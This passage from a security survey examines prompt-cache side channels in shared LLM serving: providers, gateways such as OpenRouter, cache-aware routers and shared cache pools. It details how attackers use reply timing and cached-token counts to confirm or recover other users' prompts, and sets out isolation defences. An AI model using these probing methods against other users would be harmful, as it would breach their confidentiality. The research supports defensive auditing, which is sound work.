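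The protection is weaker for a company that resells access. Suppose a software company offers a contract-review assistant to 400 rival law firms, all through one OpenAI organisation. OpenAI treats the firms as a single customer, so its promise to keep customers' caches separate doesn't prevent them from sharing one. Firms that advise competing bidders often hold the same draft contract. If the application puts its own instructions first and then sends the contract as a separate message, a lawyer at one firm could upload the draft and learn from a fast reply that someone at another firm had recently done the same.

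Gateways create the same situation on a larger scale when they send many customers through one account.

The software company could separate the firms itself, but how well depends on the API provider. Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation, too few to give each of the 400 firms its own. OpenAI lets an application choose a key, `prompt_cache_key`, to attach to each request. It recommends a separate key for each customer, partly to prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing across users". The company has to attach the key on its own server, since a user who could choose the key could also choose a rival's.

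The company could also keep contracts out of the cache. On the newer OpenAI models, it can mark where caching should stop, so that only the shared instructions are cached. It would then pay full price to process the contract with each new question but still save on the instructions.

### How much an attacker has to guess

Even inside a shared cache, managed APIs make it much harder to rebuild a prompt than SGLang did in the attacks by Wu and by Song, because they don't reveal a match after each correct token. Microsoft requires the first 1,024 tokens to match exactly and then counts further matches in steps of 128 tokens. Anthropic requires everything up to a marked point to be identical. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI checks for matches only at certain places, mostly the ends of messages, and only after at least 1,024 tokens.

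An attacker therefore can't recover a prompt one word at a time, but can still check whether someone has sent a particular document. A very short secret that follows known text, like the takeover target's name in the bank's standard letter, is also vulnerable because the known text counts towards the minimum length.

The attacker also has to guess before the entry expires. By default, Anthropic keeps entries for five minutes after their last use, and customers can pay more to keep them for an hour. On its newer models, OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes, and customers can pay to extend that to at least 12 hours. Google deletes cached data within 24 hours. Longer storage saves money for customers who return to a document hours later, but it also gives an attacker more time to guess what a victim sent.

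Sending and caching a thousand wrong guesses of 1,100 tokens each costs less than $3 at Anthropic's prices for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Testing a provider with two accounts

*KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (obormot, 2026), a blog post published in April, includes scripts that customers can use to run a simpler version of the audit. One account acts as the victim and repeatedly sends a secret system prompt. A second account sends five candidate prompts, one of them correct, and times each reply once. The scripts pad the candidates to roughly the same length because a short prompt that misses the cache can get a reply sooner than a long one that hits it.

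obormot wrote the scripts to test managed providers but published measurements only from two servers set up for the purpose, with times in milliseconds:

| | llama.cpp on a MacBook Pro | vLLM on a rented RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
| Length of the secret prompt | 743 tokens | 619 tokens |
| Median time on a miss | 195 | 120 |
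| Median time on a hit | 11 | 69 |
| Ratio | 17.8 | 1.75 |
| Time for the correct candidate | 45 | 76 |
| Times for the wrong candidates | 268–276 | 133–136 |

The post's ratios come from open-source engines serving two tenants without a cache salt, a setup other researchers had already measured on larger models. Because the post names no provider and reports no response from one, it is not evidence that any commercial provider leaked data in 2026.

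How easy a server is to attack depends on whether the times for hits and misses overlap, so the large difference between the two ratios matters little. On both machines, the correct candidate was far faster than all the others. But each median comes from only five readings, and even without a shared cache the correct candidate would come first one time in five by luck. The size of the gap is therefore more convincing than the ranking. A customer who wants to accuse a provider should repeat the test with new secrets and calculate a p-value as Gu and colleagues did.

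The choice of accounts matters even more. obormot suggests using a production and a staging account, or the accounts of two colleagues. If both belong to one organisation, a provider that isolates organisations from each other will still produce cache hits, and the customer may wrongly conclude that strangers can see the cache. Testing for sharing between strangers requires accounts in two separate organisations. Accounts in the same organisation can test whether its teams or applications share a cache.

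obormot argues that most systems do not separate tenants because sharing makes them faster and cheaper. That fits the defaults of the open-source engines, and it fits what Gu and colleagues found in 2024. It doesn't fit the boundaries that the five large providers document today. Smaller providers that run open-source engines are the more obvious candidates for a new test.

### Hits that appear on the bill

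An attacker on a managed API may be able to detect cache hits without timing responses. Providers charge less for cached tokens, so they tell the customer how many each request used. OpenAI and Microsoft report the number in a field named `cached_tokens`, and Anthropic reports it in `cache_read_input_tokens`. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* lists similar fields for Bedrock.

In an example from Microsoft, a prompt has 1,566 tokens and the reply lists 1,408 of them as cached, which is the first 1,024 plus three steps of 128. An attacker who received this reply would learn that the guess was right for at least 1,408 tokens, and perhaps where it went wrong.

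Network noise and server load don't affect the count, so an attacker can read it accurately from anywhere. This matters most for text that a victim sends only once, because a timing attack can't average several readings of it. A provider that delayed its fast replies to hide cache hits would still reveal them through the count.

Removing the field would not be enough while the discount remained, because an attacker who can see the charge for a single request can tell whether Anthropic read the prompt from the cache or wrote it there. With Claude Sonnet 5, a 10,000-token prompt costs 0.2 cents to read from the cache and 2.5 cents to write to it.

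The count leaks information only to people who share the cache and can see the count. At a provider that isolates organisations, an outsider's count reflects only what their own organisation has sent. Users of the contract-review assistant share a cache with their rivals, but the provider sends the count to the software company's server, so they see it only if the company passes it on, for example by showing what each question cost. Otherwise they can rely only on response times. Employees who have their own API keys see the count in every reply.

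Customers can also use the cached-token count to check whether a provider shares its cache between organisations. An account in one organisation sends a long random text, then an account in another sends the same text. If the second reply reports cached tokens, the two organisations share a cache. At DeepSeek in 2024, the count revealed hits that the timing test had missed, so it can be more sensitive than timing.

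A count of zero is weaker evidence because the field records what the provider charges for, which may not match what the server did. OpenAI says that a request can qualify for the cached price without reusing stored keys and values or getting a faster reply. A provider could also reuse another customer's stored keys and values but charge full price, so the count would be zero even though the reply came early. OpenAI describes `prompt_cache_key` on newer models mainly as a way to keep "separate cache accounting", so a developer who relies on the key to keep customers apart should measure reply times as well as read the counts.

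## Gateways that send many customers through one account

A gateway forwards its customers' requests to model providers, usually under accounts that the gateway owns. OpenRouter, one of the best known, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month. Each customer has a separate OpenRouter key and bill, but OpenRouter signs in to providers such as OpenAI with its own credentials. OpenAI promises not to share caches between organisations, but requests sent through OpenRouter's account all belong to one organisation, so two unrelated customers can share a cache without OpenAI breaking that promise.

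The 400 law firms that shared one contract-review assistant were in the same position, but their lawyers could usually detect a cache hit only by timing the answers. OpenRouter's customers also receive the number of cached tokens with each reply, according to OpenRouter's guide to prompt caching, so they can often detect a hit without timing anything.

### Three routes to one provider

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether OpenRouter's customers share caches. The experiments ran from 12 November to 8 December 2025 on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, all of which say they keep organisations' caches apart. Fahey reached each provider in three ways: directly, through OpenRouter with OpenRouter's credentials, and through OpenRouter with the tester's own provider keys, an option called "bring your own key". On each route, victim and attacker used the same account in one run and different accounts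 in another, giving six scenarios per provider. The same-account runs show whether the cache works.

Each scenario had 250 pairs of measurements. In each pair, the attacker first timed a new random prompt. Then the victim sent another random prompt, and half a second later the attacker timed one with the same first 3,891 tokens but a different last 205. Alternating the two kinds of measurement meant a slow hour at the provider would affect both. Fahey gives a total of about 9,000 requests, which matches two timed requests per pair, not counting the victim's.

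Fahey looked for cache hits in both the timings and the cached-token counts. The timing test and its threshold, a p-value below $10^{-8}$, come from *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. The table shows the results for two accounts.

| Provider and model | Direct | OpenRouter's credentials | Customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | No hits reported (p = 0.69) | Hits in 4.8% of requests (p = 0.61) | No hits reported (p = 0.16) |
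| Groq, gpt-oss-20b | No hits reported (p = 0.0083) | Hits in 100% of the replies that gave a count (p = 0.0017) | No hits reported (p = 0.69) |
| Fireworks, Qwen3-8B | No timing difference (p = 0.61) | Replies 42 milliseconds faster on average (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No timing difference (p = 0.61) |

Unrelated customers shared a cache at all three providers when their requests used OpenRouter's credentials, but Fahey found no sharing on the other two routes. The evidence differs by provider, coming entirely from the counts at Groq and entirely from timing at Fireworks.

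OpenAI's 4.8% is about 12 of 250 requests. Fahey's rule for the counts requires hits in more than half the requests, so this result fails it. The rule seems too strict here, because nobody else could have sent the same 3,891 random letters, and so even one genuine hit shows that two accounts shared a cache.

It is less clear why hits between accounts were so rare, when two requests from the same OpenRouter account hit far more often. One possible explanation is how OpenAI chooses a machine. An OpenAI forum post, *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, says that OpenAI routes prompts by organisation and opening tokens, and that a user label sent with the request can also affect the choice. In July 2026 OpenRouter documented that it sends a hashed identity for each account to providers that require one to trace abuse. If it already did so in 2025, two accounts' requests would usually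 have gone to different machines and reached the same one only by chance. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody has tested it.

On Groq, cache hits were slower than misses. With one account and direct access, hits took 0.77 seconds on average and misses took 0.46, even though the replies confirmed that the hits' tokens had come from the cache. Perhaps the machine that held the prompt was busier than the others. An attacker who assumed that faster replies were hits would have tended to mistake misses for hits and hits for misses. The count of cached tokens in the replies would have been a better guide.

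Fahey's text also gives the p-values for direct access from two accounts as at least 0.13, but the results table lists 0.0083 for Groq. This is probably noise, because Groq reported no cached tokens there, and the chance of at least one value that low in six comparisons where no sharing was expected is about 5%. The direct result for Fireworks is less certain because it depends on timing alone, and a leak as rare as OpenAI's 4.8% would have changed the timings too little to notice.

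The experiment tested only one model per provider, so it can't show how common the sharing was across OpenRouter's catalogue. Random prompts make each hit convincing, but they don't show how often an attacker could guess something a real customer had sent. Fahey recovered no customer's prompt and did not try to.

### Which step merges the customers

A customer who brings their own key may also get different servers, a different queue and different routing, any of which might explain the missing hits. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to CacheProbe in *KeyPooling* and vary one factor at a time.

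Their basic test takes four requests. One customer sends a long random text, a second customer sends the same text, the first sends it again, and the second sends something unrelated. If the cached token counts are 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0, the second customer has read a cache entry that the first one created. If they are 0, 0, 1,408 and 0, the two customers' caches are probably separate. The third count shows that the text was cached, so a failure to cache it doesn't explain the second customer's zero. However, that customer's request could have gone to a different machine.

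Sun and colleagues ran this test on five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. They set up two customers on each and gave both the same provider account, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The second customer read the first one's entry in all ten combinations of gateway and provider. This result was to be expected, given what the two providers document.

By default, none of the five gateways uses the customer's identity to choose a provider account. Three choose again for every request, so an operator who buys ten accounts to separate customers instead spreads each customer's prompts over ten caches. To keep customers apart, the operator has to tie each one to its own account and turn off the fallback that retries a failed request on another customer's account.

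When the researchers gave the two customers separate provider accounts and changed nothing else, the hits disappeared on both gateways where they tried it, NewAPI and LiteLLM. This supports Fahey's conclusion that the pooled credentials caused the hits.

A gateway can keep customers separate on some paths but not others. Sub2API gave each customer a separate cache label when it used its dedicated connector for Grok, xAI's family of models. Its general OpenAI-style connector passed on whatever label the customer supplied, so customers who supplied the same label shared a cache. Gateways can also forward requests to other gateways. In one test, the second gateway replaced the label that the first had attached, and cache hits between customers returned. An operator therefore can't promise separation without knowing what every later service does.

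Google's Gemini differed in that its automatic cache showed no reads between customers in any valid test. Gemini also has a cache that customers must create with a separate request, which four of the five gateways rejected.

Sun and colleagues also returned to OpenRouter. On one route, cache hits crossed between customers in all five tests that used OpenRouter's credentials and in none of the five that used customers' own keys. They then looked at the 28 closed chat models in OpenRouter's daily top-50 rankings from 26 July to 1 August 2026. Twelve had at least one route where customers shared a cache, one showed no sharing on the route tested, eleven gave inconclusive results, and four went untested. The twelve accounted for 7.1% of all OpenRouter's traffic, but the share of requests that a stranger could detect may be much smaller. All the tests used the same pair of accounts, and another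 pair might have used different caches.

Sharing also occurred at independent services, though less reliably. On the default routes of two services that run Sub2API, it occurred in only two of nine valid tests at one and one of eight at the other. An attacker there would often miss text that the victim had sent.

### From checking a text to reading one

Most of these results concern an attacker who already has a text and wants to know whether somebody has sent it. Providers' minimum lengths do little to prevent this when the victim uses a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software with a model's help. Such agents put long instructions before the user's request, and many versions are public. Sun and colleagues examined 17 sets of these instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and each contained at least 1,559 tokens that stay the same on every run. An attacker can copy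 those tokens to pass the common 1,024-token minimum, then begin guessing from the point where the private text starts.

On one route, the researchers also recovered a secret one word at a time. Some Grok models report a match after each correct token, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't. A victim account sent a Grok model about 960 known words followed by eight secret words through a commercial gateway. Each secret word came from the same list of four. At the first position, three of the four candidates returned a count of 1,126 cached tokens, and the correct one, "bone", returned 1,127.

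The researchers sent every guess in a second context, with an opening the victim had never used, and compared the counts to avoid mistaking the attacker's own cached guesses for the victim's text. They then repeated the whole attack without the victim, and no candidate stood out. The real attack got all eight words right, which random guessing would do once in 65,536 attempts. The attack took 258 requests, including the repeat, and less than a minute.

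The conditions were unusually favourable because the attacker knew the four possible words, and each was a single token. With eight candidates per position, the right word still stood out at all seven positions tested, but in each of two runs one of the other guesses missed the cache and the procedure stopped. The researchers calculate that recovering eight positions from a list of 2,048 words would take 98,370 requests, and the victim's entry would have to stay in the cache throughout. Reporting also varies within one model family. Of eleven Grok models on one gateway, only one consistently reported in single-token steps, while two reported in blocks of 128. Sun and colleagues say they found no stable commercial route on which an attacker could extract arbitrary text.

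### What prompt_cache_key separates

A gateway with one OpenAI account can attach a different `prompt_cache_key` to each customer's requests. On models before GPT-5.6, this key is a routing hint. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* recommends it for sending prompts with the same opening to the same machine, so its purpose is to increase reuse. Different keys tend to send customers to different machines, but Fahey points out that two keys can lead to the same machine because the number of machines is finite. Nothing then prevents one customer from reading the other's cache entry.

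Sun and colleagues tried such a key with NewAPI and a real OpenAI model. The gateway computed each customer's key from their identity and a secret, so that no customer could forge another's. When customers shared a key, one reused another's text in all three trials. With computed keys, this happened in none of three trials, and customers could still reuse their own text. The result is encouraging, but three trials can't rule out occasional collisions. If two keys led to the same machine 4.8% of the time, the rate Fahey saw between OpenRouter accounts, there would still be an 86% chance of seeing no reuse between customers in three trials.

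From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI does not use the prompt cache key to route requests and instead offers it for separate accounting. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* explains that after the key changes, a response can report a miss "without a physical cache miss". The server may therefore have reused the stored attention keys and values without reporting it.

That denies the attacker the count, but a hit may still make the reply arrive sooner. Until OpenAI documents that the key also separates the stored data, a gateway should rely on it only to keep hits out of the count.

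Other providers offer stronger separation between customers. Fireworks accepts a `prompt_cache_isolation_key` that becomes part of the cache key, and says that requests with different values will not share entries. Weights & Biases, which sells hosted models to developers, lets customers set a cache salt for the same purpose. A gateway could set either field to a different value for each of its customers. If it leaves the field out, its customers usually share a cache by default. Tinfoil, another provider, warns in its documentation that all requests under one API identity use one cache unless the application sends a secret for each user.

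### Who can fix it

The provider can reasonably argue that it separated organisations as promised, and that a company sending all its traffic through one organisation appears to be asking for a shared cache. The gateway's operator can reply that it only forwards requests and doesn't run the cache. Fahey describes this as a gap in shared responsibility that both sides may miss unless someone tests for it.

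The gateway has the weaker defence, because only it knows which requests come from unrelated customers, and those customers deal with it, often without knowing which provider account carries their prompts. OpenRouter evidently knows how to separate customers in its own cache. *Response Caching* (Thomas, 2026) explains that when OpenRouter introduced a store of complete answers in April 2026, it made the customer's API key part of the label for each answer, so two customers who send the same request get separate entries.

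But a gateway can't always give every customer a separate account. OpenAI does not let customers create additional organisations themselves, and Anthropic limits them to 100 workspaces. If a gateway spreads 10,000 customers evenly over 100 workspaces, any two customers have about a 1% chance of sharing one. An attacker who opens 100 accounts, each assigned at random, has about a 63% chance of landing in a chosen victim's workspace at least once. A cache hit in a workspace of 100 customers also narrows down who sent the text more than a hit in a pool of 10,000 does.

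Sun and colleagues estimated that giving every customer a separate cache would more than double the cost of full sharing. They based this on a replay of 5,713 requests from public conversations, with agents' standard instructions added at the start. Sharing only those public instructions and separating the rest would add 1.7 to 2.5%. This split would be dependable only if providers enforced it, so both studies recommend that providers offer cheap, enforced labels that a gateway can attach to each customer.

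Customers can meanwhile bring their own provider keys. The provider then treats each customer as a separate organisation, so its boundary between organisations also separates the gateway's customers from each other. They give up the convenience of one account and any prices the gateway has negotiated. The protection also depends on the gateway never retrying a failed request with its own credentials, since that would put the prompt back in the shared pool. A company that runs LiteLLM for a single trust domain doesn't need separate keys.

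Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, then did not respond to the invitation. By June 2026 its caching guide described how it sends later requests in a conversation to the same provider, which makes cache hits more likely, but did not mention any separation between customers inside the provider's cache. Tests by Sun and colleagues that summer found that customers still shared a cache.

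## Cache-aware routers over a shared pool of servers

Two OpenRouter customers who shared one OpenAI account rarely hit each other's cache entries, possibly because OpenAI usually sent their requests to different machines. A plain load balancer picks servers at random or in turn, so a repeated prompt often reaches a server that has never processed it. A cache-aware router tries to send each request to a server that already has the prompt's opening in its cache, which saves prefill work. This also tends to send an attacker's guess to the server that holds the victim's text.

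### How a router weighs cached text against load

Dynamo, NVIDIA's open-source software for large deployments, spreads requests over many copies of an engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which it calls workers. NVIDIA's *Router Design* describes the steps:

1. Each worker reports every block it stores or evicts.
2. The router combines the reports into one tree of cached openings and marks which workers hold each block.
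3. When a request arrives, the router splits it into blocks, computes their fingerprints and counts how many opening blocks each worker has cached.
4. It calculates a cost for each worker and picks the lowest.

The tree covers every cached block on every worker, and Pei, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Flash Indexer*, report that it can handle over 100 million operations per second. In its simplest form, the cost of a worker is

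$$\text{cost} = (P - m) + D,$$

where $P$ is the number of prompt blocks the worker would have to process, including the new request's, $m$ is the number of those it can take from its cache, and $D$ is the number of blocks its answers in progress would occupy. NVIDIA gives this example:

| Worker | Prompt blocks ($P$) | Already cached ($m$) | Decode blocks ($D$) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
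| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

Worker 3 has the longest match, but the request goes to worker 2, which is less busy. An attacker's guess therefore doesn't always reach the server with the victim's entry. With these weights, each cached block offsets one block of extra load, so a guess that matches 100 blocks reaches the right server unless that server has at least 100 blocks more work than another. Guesses reach the right server more reliably when the attacker already knows a longer stretch of the text.

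NVIDIA gives no rule for choosing between workers with equal costs. Operators can set a "temperature" that makes the router choose at random while favoring workers with lower costs, and tied workers then have equal chances.

llm-d, an open-source router for Kubernetes clusters, comes in two versions, which llm-d's *Prefix-Cache Aware Routing* compares. The precise version relies on reports from the servers, as Dynamo does. The approximate version only records where it recently sent each opening and assumes the text is still there. Reports take a moment to arrive, so the precise version can also add a provisional entry as soon as it has chosen a server. According to llm-d's *KV-Cache Indexer*, this entry lasts two seconds by default, which lets a second request follow the first before the server has reported anything.

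### Finding one entry among 16 servers

Suppose a service has 16 equally busy servers, uses no cache salts and never evicts cache entries. A victim sends a long document, and later a stranger sends the same document to find out whether anyone else has. The table shows the chance that the stranger's first probe reaches a server that can reuse the victim's entry.

| | Victim sent it once | Victim sent ten requests that begin with it |
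|---|---|---|
| Separate caches, random routing | 6% | 48% |
| Separate caches, cache-aware routing | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| One cache for the cluster, any routing | 100% | 100% |

With random routing, a single request leaves a copy on one of the 16 servers. Ten requests with the same opening leave copies of it on $16\,(1-(15/16)^{10}) \approx 7.6$ servers on average. A chat program that resends the conversation with every message would spread its opening this way, so random routing protects a long conversation much less than a single question.

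Cache-aware routing also sends a repeated probe to the server that holds the copy left by the first, so the stranger still gets only one clean reading. Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Isonomy* that sending several probes at almost the same time doesn't avoid this.

Random routing still allows a slower attack. If the attacker keeps sending the same document, each server without a copy produces exactly one miss. With 16 servers, the total is 16 misses if the victim never sent the document and 15 if the victim sent it once. After 100 probes, there is a 97.5% chance that every server has received at least one, so the count almost always reveals whether the victim sent the document. This assumes that the attacker knows the number of servers and can reliably tell hits from misses, which is easy if replies include the number of cached tokens. The attack would be impractical on a service with thousands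 of servers, where cache entries are added and evicted during the count. On a small cluster, random routing forces the attacker to send perhaps a hundred times as many probes but doesn't prevent the attack.

### Attacks tested behind a router

Only one published attack seems to have been tested behind a cache-aware router. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) detect a cache hit from its effect on other requests. When a guess hits the cache, the server skips some prefill work, so every request waiting behind the guess finishes earlier. The attacker surrounds the guess with short requests that each ask for one token, then counts the engine steps they take to finish. On an idle vLLM server, a 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Delaying the reply to the guess would not hide the speedup in the other requests.

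The attacker's score is the chance of answering "cached" when the text was cached, minus the chance of answering "cached" when it was not. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 for texts of at least 4,096 tokens in a group of harder tests, which included a production router over two and four servers, other GPUs and a 70-billion-parameter model.

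The attack works only if the short requests wait in the same server's queue as the guess and no other customer's request arrives in between. To read a 1,024-token text on a server running at half capacity, the attacker sends 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. A strict limit on bursts would make this harder, though an attacker could spread the requests over a few accounts. Operators who use SGLang currently have to enforce such a limit outside the router, because the project replaced its old router with one that does not yet support rate limiting, according to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026).

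Other customers' traffic is a bigger obstacle. The attacker needs a quiet period, and even on a single server, this occurs at least 80% of the time only if other customers send fewer than about ten requests per second. For a pool, the calculation includes arrivals at all its servers, so the attacker gets fewer clean readings when the pool is busy.

This may be why the same two researchers, Sun and Xiao, found no such signal at large providers. For *Isonomy*, they sent either a very long prompt or one of 64 tokens to the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and checked whether short requests sent just before and after it could reveal which it was. The prompt's own reply time usually revealed its length, but the short requests did no better than measurement noise would. A cache hit changes a server's work by less than these long prompts did, so it should be even harder to detect. The researchers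 tested only one small model from each provider, but the results suggest that the attack mainly threatens small pools.

No published attack appears to recover text from the router's choice of server alone. That choice affects ordinary timing attacks, because the router can send a request to a busier server on a cache hit than it would on a miss. This may have happened in Fahey's tests of Groq.

### One cache for the whole cluster

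A router can only choose among the cached copies that exist, so if the server with the best match is overloaded, the router must either leave the request in a long queue or send it to another server that must repeat the prefill. In *Randomization Boosts KV Caching, Learning Balances Query Load*, Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026) describe balancing load and maximising cache hits as inherently conflicting goals. A cache that all the servers can read removes much of this conflict.

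Several open-source systems provide a shared cache. LMCache lets one engine process a text and other engines reuse the result. SGLang's documentation lists three tiers in its HiCache system: GPU memory, the host computer's ordinary memory, and storage shared over a network. Mooncake, from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, can serve as the shared tier. Each GPU machine contributes some memory or disk space, and a central "master" records which blocks exist and where. A server that needs a block copies it over a fast network directly into its GPU.

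Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of data centres, hosts Kimi K2.5 on its Workers AI service. The model has over a trillion parameters and needs at least eight H100 GPUs per copy. In *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* (2026), Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov explain that customers can attach a session label to their requests, which helps Cloudflare send each request to the region that has already processed the conversation. When Cloudflare's heaviest internal users adopted the label, the share of input tokens that came from the cache rose from 60% to 80% at peak times.

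Within a cluster, Cloudflare used Mooncake. Paired with LMCache or HiCache, it lets every machine reuse what any other has processed, so the load balancer no longer needs to keep a session on one machine. An attacker therefore only needs to reach the right cluster, rather than a particular machine in it. Chen and colleagues discuss performance but do not say how the shared cache separates customers.

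A shared cache can make serving much more efficient. Qiao, Le and colleagues replayed 610 recorded coding-agent sessions, with a median of 33 model calls each, in *Serving Agentic Workloads at Scale with vLLM x Mooncake*. On 12 GPUs, adding the shared cache raised the hit rate from 1.7% to 92.2%, increased throughput 3.8-fold, and cut the median time to first token by a factor of 46. In a second test with up to 60 GPUs, the hit rate stayed above 95% even though requests went to the servers in turn, regardless of where data was cached.

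These figures strongly support sharing a cache between servers, but they give much less support for sharing it between customers, because an agent's prompt consists mostly of its own earlier work, which the same customer sent minutes before. In the second test, each simulated session began with 20,000 tokens of common instructions and 10,000 of its own, then ran for 30 turns, each adding 2,048 tokens of input and 900 of output. One session submits about 2.18 million prompt tokens. If every earlier token is available from the cache, including the common instructions, the servers have to compute only about 69,000 of them, a hit rate of 96.8%. If each session has to process the common instructions once for itself instead of reusing another customer's copy, the servers compute 89,000 and the hit rate is 95.9%.

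The efficiency loss is larger than the change in hit rate suggests, because 20,000 extra tokens are 29% more prefill work, but it is far smaller than the loss from giving up the shared pool. In *Isonomy*'s experiments, keeping accounts separate retained 94.5% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing. Sun, Cai and colleagues reported a much larger loss from separate caches in their study of gateways, but common instructions make up more of the work in short conversations.

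### Slower storage gives an attacker more time

Cheaper storage can hold a prompt much longer than GPU memory can. 杨 (2026), in *vLLM 联合 AMD 验证*, reports tests by vLLM and the chip maker AMD using the Kimi K3 model. In these tests, 1.8 terabytes of ordinary memory, worth about $76,000, held about 31 minutes of cached data, while about $59,000 of solid-state disks could hold a full day's worth. At equal capacity, the disks came within 1% of the memory's throughput because the servers read from them while requests were still queued.

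Suppose a victim sends a document once, at a random time, and an attacker checks once a day whether it is cached. If cache entries last 31 minutes, the attacker finds it about 2% of the time. If they last 24 hours, the attacker almost always finds it. Cloudflare uses solid-state disks to keep sessions cached longer, which improves its hit rate.

Longer storage makes it easier to discover that somebody sent a text once, but harder to test the same text repeatedly, because the attacker's own probe is stored too. The attacker may have to wait a day for that copy to expire, whereas on a single GPU a short burst of unrelated requests could push it out. By Qiao and colleagues' figures, 100,000 tokens of a Kimi 2.5 prompt take about 3.8 gigabytes, so filling a 1.8-terabyte pool would take around 47 million tokens.

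The router affects whether the attacker can reach an old entry again. According to NVIDIA's *Using HiCache*, Dynamo's router by default counts only blocks in GPU memory, so it treats a server that has moved the victim's text to its own ordinary memory the same as one that never had it. The attacker's chance of reaching that server then falls back towards 1 in 16. Operators can make the router count the slower tiers too. With a shared pool, any server can fetch the text, so the attacker doesn't need to reach the original one.

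Cache tiers could also reveal how recently someone used a text, since a hit in GPU memory should be faster than one fetched from disk. To do this, an attacker would have to distinguish three or more reply times instead of two.

### Carrying the customer's identity through every layer

A cache salt has to reach only one cache on a single server, but in a pool it has to reach every server, every storage tier and the router's index. If a server or storage tier ignores the salt, customers can hit each other's entries there, just as they could without a salt. If only the index ignores it, customers can't reuse each other's entries, but the router still sends an attacker's guess at a prompt to the victim's server because the index shows a match. The request doesn't get a cache hit, but it does join that server's queue. Any leak would be much weaker than a cache hit, since the attacker would have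 to work out which server handled the request.

vLLM includes the salt in the first block's fingerprint, and the chain carries it into all the later ones. In the Mooncake design that Qiao and colleagues describe, vLLM looks up the shared pool by hashing the prompt's blocks, so the salt should separate customers there as well, provided that both use the same fingerprints. LMCache applies the salt in its storage too. Cao (2026), in *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache*, describes encryption with a separate key for each salt, and LMCache also lets operators limit how much space each salt may use. Encryption protects the stored data from someone who gets hold of the disk, while the salt in the lookup is what prevents hits between customers.

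Routers handle salts less consistently. NVIDIA's *Standalone KV Indexer* covers a version of Dynamo's index that runs as a separate service. As of August 2026, a program that sends the index a prompt's tokens can include a salt, and identical prompts with different salts do not match. A program that sends fingerprints instead has to add the salt before computing them. llm-d's documentation says that its precise index distinguishes prompts with different images or model adapters, but doesn't mention salts. An operator who combines llm-d with salted servers should check whether one customer's cached prompt still affects where the router sends another customer's identical prompt.

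An upgrade can also remove the separation between tenants without producing an error. In June 2026, NVIDIA documented a `tenant_id` field that gave each tenant its own tree in the index. By August, the index still accepted the field but ignored it, and operators had to use a new field, `routing_group`, to separate groups of servers. An operator who kept sending only `tenant_id` would have put all the tenants of a model back in one tree. The router would again match one tenant's prompts against another's, though this alone would not let tenants read each other's cache entries, because the servers apply their own salts.

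Customer identity can also get lost when one program passes a label to another. In February, thorjohnsen (2026) noticed that TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, left out the salt when it converted a block's label into a form it could store or send. The proposed fix doesn't mention any leak. But a program receiving these labels could not have distinguished two customers' copies of the same text, even if both customers had set their salts correctly.

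A routing group can give one customer a single-tenant set of servers behind a shared router, so another customer's guesses at a prompt never reach them. The protection is incomplete if those servers also read from a cache that other customers use. This arrangement is becoming easier to buy. *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache that Alibaba Cloud sells as a separate service, which customers connect to their own vLLM or SGLang engines. A company that connects its rented, dedicated GPUs to such a service also needs to know how the service separates its customers.

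## Shared platforms inside one organisation

A company that rents its own servers and keeps its own cache doesn't share them with other customers, but its users may still have secrets from one another. Suppose a retail bank runs one model server. The fraud team uses the model to review suspicious accounts, branch staff use it to answer questions at the counter, and customers use it through a chatbot on the bank's website. All the requests arrive under one organisation account.

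| Who sends requests | What they may see | What they must not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigators | Any account and any investigation | Nothing on this server |
| Branch staff | Accounts of the customers they are serving | Which accounts the fraud team is reviewing |
| Chatbot customers | Their own accounts | Anything about other customers or investigations |

Branch staff may not read what investigators type, even though investigators may read whatever branch staff type, so the two groups can't share a trust domain. A clerk who found out that the fraud team was reviewing an account could warn its owner, and many countries forbid banks to tip off customers they have reported for suspected money laundering. Each chatbot customer is also a separate trust domain.

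Isolating the cache by organisation keeps other companies out but doesn't separate these groups from each other. As Sun and Xiao point out, a provider can identify only accounts, so any finer boundary has to come from software that can distinguish the groups, which at the bank means the three applications. Unless they label their requests, the server can't distinguish an investigator's prompt from a customer's.

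Standard advice can lead an organisation to overlook this problem. vLLM's security guide, *Security*, says that people who may benefit from each other's cached text can share a cache salt, giving users "within the same organization" as an example, and that single-tenant deployments don't need salts. This advice is reasonable if everyone in the organisation belongs to one trust domain, but a bank that applied it to a single organisation account would put its investigators and its chatbot customers in the same cache.

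Testing the model's answers won't reveal a timing leak either. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) treats a company's departments as tenants, with employee salary records belonging to human resources. No prompt in its tests extracted another department's data, but the tests covered only what the model would disclose in its answers, and a clerk at the bank could learn from the timing of replies without the model disclosing anything.

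### Who can probe whom

The applications' instructions partly separate the groups. The chatbot puts its instructions before whatever a customer types, so a customer can probe other chatbot users but can't reproduce the opening of an investigator's prompt. If the branch application also has its own instructions, a clerk with no other access can probe only other clerks.

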